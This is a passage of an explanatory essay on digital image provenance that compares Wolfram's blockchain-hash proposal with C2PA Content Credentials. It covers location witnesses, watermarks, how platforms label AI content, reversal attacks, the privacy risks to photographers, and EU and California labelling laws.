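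A better approach is to have someone other than the phone's owner confirm the location. Starling Lab's *5G Network Attestation* (2024) assumes that phone owners can manipulate every kind of metadata, and describes work with T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Vonage to use the mobile network to confirm where a phone is. To fake a location, the phone's owner would then have to deceive the network operator or persuade it to lie.

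Brito, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Proof-of-Location for Content Provenance*, spread trust across four fixed devices, such as street lamps or kiosks, which they call witnesses. Each witness exchanges rapid radio signals with the phone and times the replies. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a phone 20 metres away needs at least 133 nanoseconds to answer. The phone can appear farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't appear closer than it is. At least three of the four witnesses have to confirm the phone's position within the same short interval, so a single compromised witness can't produce a false proof.

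Brito and colleagues tested this design in a computer simulation, with 1,000 runs for each situation. The witnesses accepted every claim from an honest phone well inside the zone and rejected every claim from an attacker outside the accepted range. Near the boundary, they accepted only 36% of an honest phone's claims. The researchers present the simulation as a feasibility check and haven't yet tried the system on real hardware. Someone would also have to install the witnesses before the event being photographed took place.

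### A real camera and a false scene

Even if a secure camera with an uncopyable key signs a picture at a proven time and place, a forger can still use it to photograph a fake shown on a high-quality screen. The signature, date, Wi-Fi networks and air pressure would all be genuine, and a loudspeaker could supply the right sounds. At the 2019 hearing, Representative Himes worried that a forger could fake the feed between the camera and the viewer. Signing the footage inside the camera prevents that, but it doesn't stop a forger from filming a screen.

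Sony's cameras can record information at the moment of capture that shows whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. As of December 2026, this works only for still photographs, and the signing licence costs $24.99 a year. Sony does not report how often the check fails.

The check can't detect a staged scene, because actors and props are three-dimensional. A photographer can pay two men to fight in front of a polling station and take an authentic picture that appears to show election violence. Sony warns that its reports don't verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

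Brito and colleagues call both tricks scene spoofing. To detect it, they propose that each witness also compare its own view of the street, the background sound and the nearby radio beacons with what the phone submits. This would expose a screen placed in front of the phone, because the street lamp's view would differ from the phone's. In the simulation, the witnesses had to confirm that a red car was present. They accepted 97% of the claims when the car was there and none when it wasn't.

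That test is easy because it never includes a fake that shows the red car and adds a person who wasn't there. The design also requires only a similarity score above 0.70 between the phone's picture and a witness's view, so small edits might well pass. If people were paid to stage a fight, the street lamp would record the same fight as the camera. Brito and colleagues accept that witnesses can confirm that a scene was real but not that the story about it is true. They also acknowledge the loss of privacy, since the witnesses would observe everyone else on the street.

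### What a registered hash guarantees

Near the end of the essay, Wolfram writes that "the very presence of a hash can guarantee when an image was acquired". The word "acquired" suggests that a camera recorded something, but computing a hash doesn't require a camera. Someone can generate a fake, sign it with a valid key and register it as easily as a photographer can register a real picture. The image viewer that Wolfram describes would compare the fake with the ledger, find that everything matched, and show its creation time and creator just as it would for a real picture.

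The guarantee is only that this exact file existed by the time of the entry. Later in the same sentence, Wolfram writes more carefully that sensor data "can give confidence" that something actually happened. That is fair if the sensors belong to somebody the forger can't control, but much too generous if they are in the forger's own phone.

His comparison with web browsers supports the narrow reading. A fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own address, and its site will then pass the browser's check. Young and colleagues likewise point out that valid provenance doesn't prove that media content is true, and that how far to believe it depends on how far one trusts the signer. A viewer built on Wolfram's plan could accurately display "this file existed by 12:20 on Wednesday, and this key signed it", but it would have no basis for labelling the file "real".

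## What happens when pictures are copied, edited and viewed

Few people see the exact file that a camera recorded. Newsrooms crop photographs, websites shrink them and messaging apps compress them. Each change gives the file a new hash, so the image viewer Wolfram wanted would give the same warning for a shrunken photograph as for a forged one. If Doermann was right at the 2019 hearing that everything posted online gets modified in some way, the viewer would warn people about almost every picture, and they would soon ignore it.

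### Matching a copy to its original

One remedy is a soft hash, or fingerprint, which stays similar when a picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Compressing the photograph might flip one or two of these 64 bits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about half of them. Software can therefore search a database of registered pictures for the nearest match.

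But erasing a weapon from someone's hand might also flip only one or two bits. Two different pictures can have the same soft hash, and an attacker can adjust pixels to make this happen. In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues compare the main methods and conclude that soft hashes can't give high-confidence results and that the databases would be expensive to run. They would reserve soft hashes for investigators, who can look at both pictures, and for finding copies of known illegal images.

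A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, too faint for people to notice. Wolfram mentions watermarks as one place to store a picture's creation time and creator. Young and colleagues would rather have the watermark hold an ID number for a signed provenance record in an online database. If a website strips the record from the file, software can read the number and fetch the record from the database. Good watermarks survive most ordinary processing, but skilled attackers can remove them, and someone who works out the algorithm can put a valid watermark on the wrong picture. A public tool for reading watermarks also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture until the tool finds no watermark.

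Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the signed record, the watermark and the soft hash. They assumed the best case, in which a secure online service had made and signed the picture. Only 20 combinations give high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed. In 16 of these, the record is still attached and its cryptographic hash matches the file. In the other four, the attached record is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches.

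All 20 therefore need an exact match, so Doermann's problem applies again. After a platform compresses a photograph, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues rate that result as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public. A watermark can restore a lost record, but it can't show that a change to the picture was harmless, so whoever makes the change has to vouch for the new version.

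### Proving what an editor changed

Wolfram thought digital signatures could guarantee that an edited video contains only stated chunks of its sources. A company called Amber was building something similar, according to *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a report by WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Amber's software hashes a recording in segments and puts the hashes on a blockchain. If a security camera records for 24 hours and only 15 minutes matter, the owner can release those 15 minutes, and anyone can check them against the hashes from the full recording.

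The owner keeps the rest of the footage private, and viewers know that nobody altered the part they see. But they don't know what happened just before it, and a misleading cut can deceive people as effectively as a fake. Wolfram suggests that news organisations let viewers click through to the raw footage, which would help.

Segment hashes work only if the editor cuts the video and changes nothing else, since brightening it would change every hash. The C2PA standard handles other edits with a signed history. When someone crops a photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record that describes the crop, links it to the earlier record and signs it. Viewers have to trust the program's description. Young and colleagues warn that if the editing program doesn't record everything that went into the picture, someone can paste in AI-generated pixels from elsewhere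 and the history won't show that AI was used.

With a cryptographic proof, viewers wouldn't have to trust the program. A newspaper could publish a cropped photograph with a proof that it was cropped, with no other change, from an original signed by a particular camera. Readers could check the proof without seeing the original, which matters if the newspaper cropped out a witness's face. To make the proof, software turns the signature check and the crop into a long list of equations and proves that it has numbers that satisfy them all. This takes far more computing than cropping the photograph. The method also needs an exact rule for each permitted edit, such as cropping or resizing, and it can't establish that a crop is fair.

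### Content Credentials and Wolfram's design

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, twenty months after Wolfram's essay. Its records, called Content Credentials, each contain a hash of the file and statements about it, such as which device made it, when, and whether anyone used AI. The device, program or company that makes the record signs it with a key, and a certificate authority vouches for the key.

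| | Wolfram's proposal | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hash is | On a public blockchain | In a signed record, usually inside the file |
| Latest possible date | Date of the blockchain entry | Timestamp from a designated authority, if the signer adds one |
| Earliest possible date | Hash of the newest block | No equivalent |
| Maker | Signature and certificate authority | Signature and certificate authority |
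| Place | Many sensor readings that software cross-checks | Location data, if the signer includes it |
| Edits | Signatures that tie a video to chunks of its sources | A linked record for each edit |
| AI-generated pictures | No special mark | The record can state that AI made or changed the picture |
| What people see | A warning if the check fails | Each platform decides |

C2PA doesn't need a blockchain because a signature is enough to reveal changes to the file or the record. A blockchain adds a date that doesn't depend on one company, and a copy of the hash that survives when a website strips the file's metadata. In 2019, WITNESS doubted that this was worth the trouble and asked developers, "Do you really need a blockchain?" It suggested that a company such as Google might supply timestamps at a fraction of the cost. It also warned that nobody can delete a fake's hash from a blockchain,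 though the signer can add a later entry to withdraw it.

Even so, Young and colleagues come close to Wolfram's idea. They want research into a shared or decentralised store of provenance records, where a photographer could deposit the original record with its date. If someone else later signed the same photograph as AI-generated, the earlier record would show that the label was false. The store needn't be a blockchain, but it would do much of what Wolfram wanted a blockchain to do.

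By December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and many smaller companies were attaching Content Credentials to AI-generated images. Leica, Sony and Canon were selling cameras that could sign photographs, and Google's Pixel phones could sign them too. However, the security researcher David Buchanan had shown in August that someone who breaks Android's protections can make a phone sign fabricated pictures. C2PA had not certified any dedicated camera under the conformance programme it launched in 2025, so software that trusts only certified products may reject signatures from the Leica, Sony and Canon cameras. Wolfram wanted to certify real pictures, but the standard seems to have spread faster among companies that generate artificial ones.

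### What platforms keep and show

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how four platforms treat provenance data. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen carried provenance signals that free tools could detect. They posted the files from empty accounts and looked for automatic AI labels 24 hours later.

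The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok says it checks for C2PA data, yet it labelled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI, whose tools embed that data. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find. This fits the case for watermarks, since Google's tool checks for one.

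The same team collected posts on sensitive subjects such as war and elections and judged by eye which ones were deepfakes. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Judging by eye is uncertain, so the upload test is stronger evidence. That test covers only AI-generated files, but a platform that strips records from those files is unlikely to preserve the records that cameras attach to real photographs.

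A photograph may lose its C2PA record before it reaches a platform. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports a case that an engineer from a North American newsroom described at a workshop that June. The newsroom's photo software stripped the record until the vendor agreed to fix it. The publishing system, which didn't support the C2PA standard, then removed the record anyway. Another news organisation had declined to take part because it thought a second mark of trust might weaken its own name.

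If a label does appear, people may misunderstand it. Several earlier user studies summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels help people recognise AI-generated content. But some also found that labels can make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images and more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label. WITNESS describes a similar effect in a 2017 Dartmouth study of news headlines, in which a general warning about misinformation also reduced belief in true headlines. People can also trust a label too much. YouTube found that viewers took the tick beside a channel's name, which only confirmed its identity, as an endorsement of the content. People could make the same mistake if Wolfram's viewer showed a sign of approval next to a registered fake.

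### Making real pictures look fake

People can exploit these misunderstandings. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for tricks that make real media look artificial or artificial media look real.

Suppose a photograph shows a police officer hitting a protester. A supporter of the police opens it in an AI editing tool, replaces a small patch of sky and saves it. The tool signs an accurate record that AI changed part of the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI", viewers will probably conclude that the assault never happened. Young and colleagues would counter this by showing where the edit is, along with a small copy of the original.

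To make a fake look real, an attacker can strip the record and watermark from an AI-generated picture, take a screenshot and sign that with a stolen camera certificate. The defence, as with any stolen key, is to revoke the certificate once somebody notices the theft. An attacker can also pass off an old picture of a disaster as today's without any cryptography, because most cameras store the date in unsigned data that anyone can edit. This works if a platform displays that date.

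Detectors are also open to a reversal attack. An attacker can feed a real photograph into an image generator, get a near copy, and show that a detector identifies the copy as AI-generated. The detector is right about the copy, but the attacker uses the result to discredit the original.

Wolfram's ledger would help against the edited sky if the photographer had registered her picture first, but not against the signed screenshot.

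Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, and that any weaker results they do show look clearly different. This would prevent some of the confusion, but most pictures would have no result until many more cameras and programs support the standard, and people would have to decide how to interpret a missing result.

### Pictures without a record

Wolfram ends with a harsh answer, "if it's not on the blockchain it didn't happen". Six months later, WITNESS adapted the same internet taunt for the title of its warning, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. The ticks are marks that apps might put on authenticated pictures, and WITNESS worried about people who couldn't get one or would be endangered by getting one.

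Some people have old phones or poor connections. Others have modified their phones to get around censorship, which also makes it harder for an app to check that nobody has tampered with the software. WITNESS notes that Amber worked mainly with American police forces to authenticate body-camera footage. At a protest, the police could have certified video while the protesters had only ordinary video, and under Wolfram's slogan only the police video would count.

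The record can also identify the person who made it. WITNESS compares the record to the tiny yellow dots that many colour printers add to each page, which helped identify Reality Winner after she leaked a document on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Human rights advocates in Yemen turned off all data collection in an app called Tella because they were afraid it would reveal their location.

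WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) uses realistic scenarios to examine the same danger in the newer standard. One, retold in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, is about a filmmaker who uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in a panel she has never opened.

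The scenario is invented, but news organisations already act on the risk. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, photographers on assignment in hostile places carry cameras without C2PA because the record could help someone track them. Without that record, their pictures look the least verified.

Better cryptography could ease this conflict. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, in case a government forces it to name her. Some signature schemes can already prove that a member of a group signed something without revealing which member. But if one of the photographers signs a fake, the agency will find it harder to discover who did it and cancel that person's key.

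WITNESS objected to making authentication compulsory, in law or in people's expectations, but not to authentication itself. It describes how Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian accused of lying about his location, recorded an appeal to the US president with Truepic's app, which verified the time and place. Al Jazeera and other large news organisations then used the video. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity after seeing footage that another app had authenticated.

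Those expectations also add to the liar's dividend. WITNESS gives an early example from Johnny Depp's dispute with his former wife, in which his lawyer objected that photographs of alleged damage to their home contained "no metadata" to confirm when they were taken. Most people's photographs would not meet a strict requirement for such metadata.

A case from July 2026 shows why authentication is still attractive. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support, which detection tools eventually identified because it contained an AI generator's watermark. A few days later his office released a real photograph to end the speculation. Some tools found no sign of AI and others gave a low probability that it had been used, but none could prove that the photograph was genuine. A signature from a secure camera, with a trusted date, would have been much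 better evidence.

Supporters reply that certifying some pictures needn't discredit the rest. The companies that WITNESS interviewed said they wanted to give people an optional way to strengthen their evidence without making viewers distrust everyone else's. Young and colleagues call for better displays and public education so that people don't dismiss genuine pictures that have no record.

The supporters' reply is right while signatures are rare, but it gets weaker as more people sign their pictures. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a news feed are fake and forgers can't sign any of them. If photographers sign 5% of the real pictures, an unsigned picture has a 10.5% chance of being fake, hardly more than before. If they sign 95%, the chance rises to 69%. Young and colleagues also expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common.

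That suspicion would be reasonable on average but badly wrong about some people. If a photographer never signs her pictures, real or fake, because she is in danger, the missing signature is no evidence about her honesty. Viewers who don't know her reasons would still apply the 69% to her pictures. Wolfram's slogan goes further, since following it would mean treating every unregistered picture as false, which would be a mistake even if the figure were 95%.

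### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act also requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, but exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not make them compulsory.

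Wolfram objected in January 2026 that nobody can define "AI-generated". The European Commission tried to draw the line in guidelines it published that July. Under these, adding or removing objects or altering a face counts as manipulation, but cropping, colour adjustment and compression don't. A creature that couldn't exist, such as a dragon, generally isn't a deepfake. In a study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, two people judged each of 450 posts using rules based on the guidelines, and the pairs agreed on 79% to 98% of their answers, depending on the question. The line is blurry, but people can apply it much more consistently than one would expect from Wolfram's objection.

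In the United States, the California AI Transparency Act also covers platforms and cameras. As Young and colleagues described the act in January 2026, while it was still being amended, providers of generative AI must add hidden marks from August 2026 and offer a public tool that detects them. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Cameras and phones made from 2028 onwards for sale in California must give users the option to record provenance data.

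The rule for cameras is the closest to Wolfram's proposal because it concerns real pictures. It leaves the choice to the photographer. Young and colleagues object that the law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, which no current method achieves against a skilled attacker. They also object that the duty to display standard provenance data may lead platforms to show unsigned dates, which anyone can edit.
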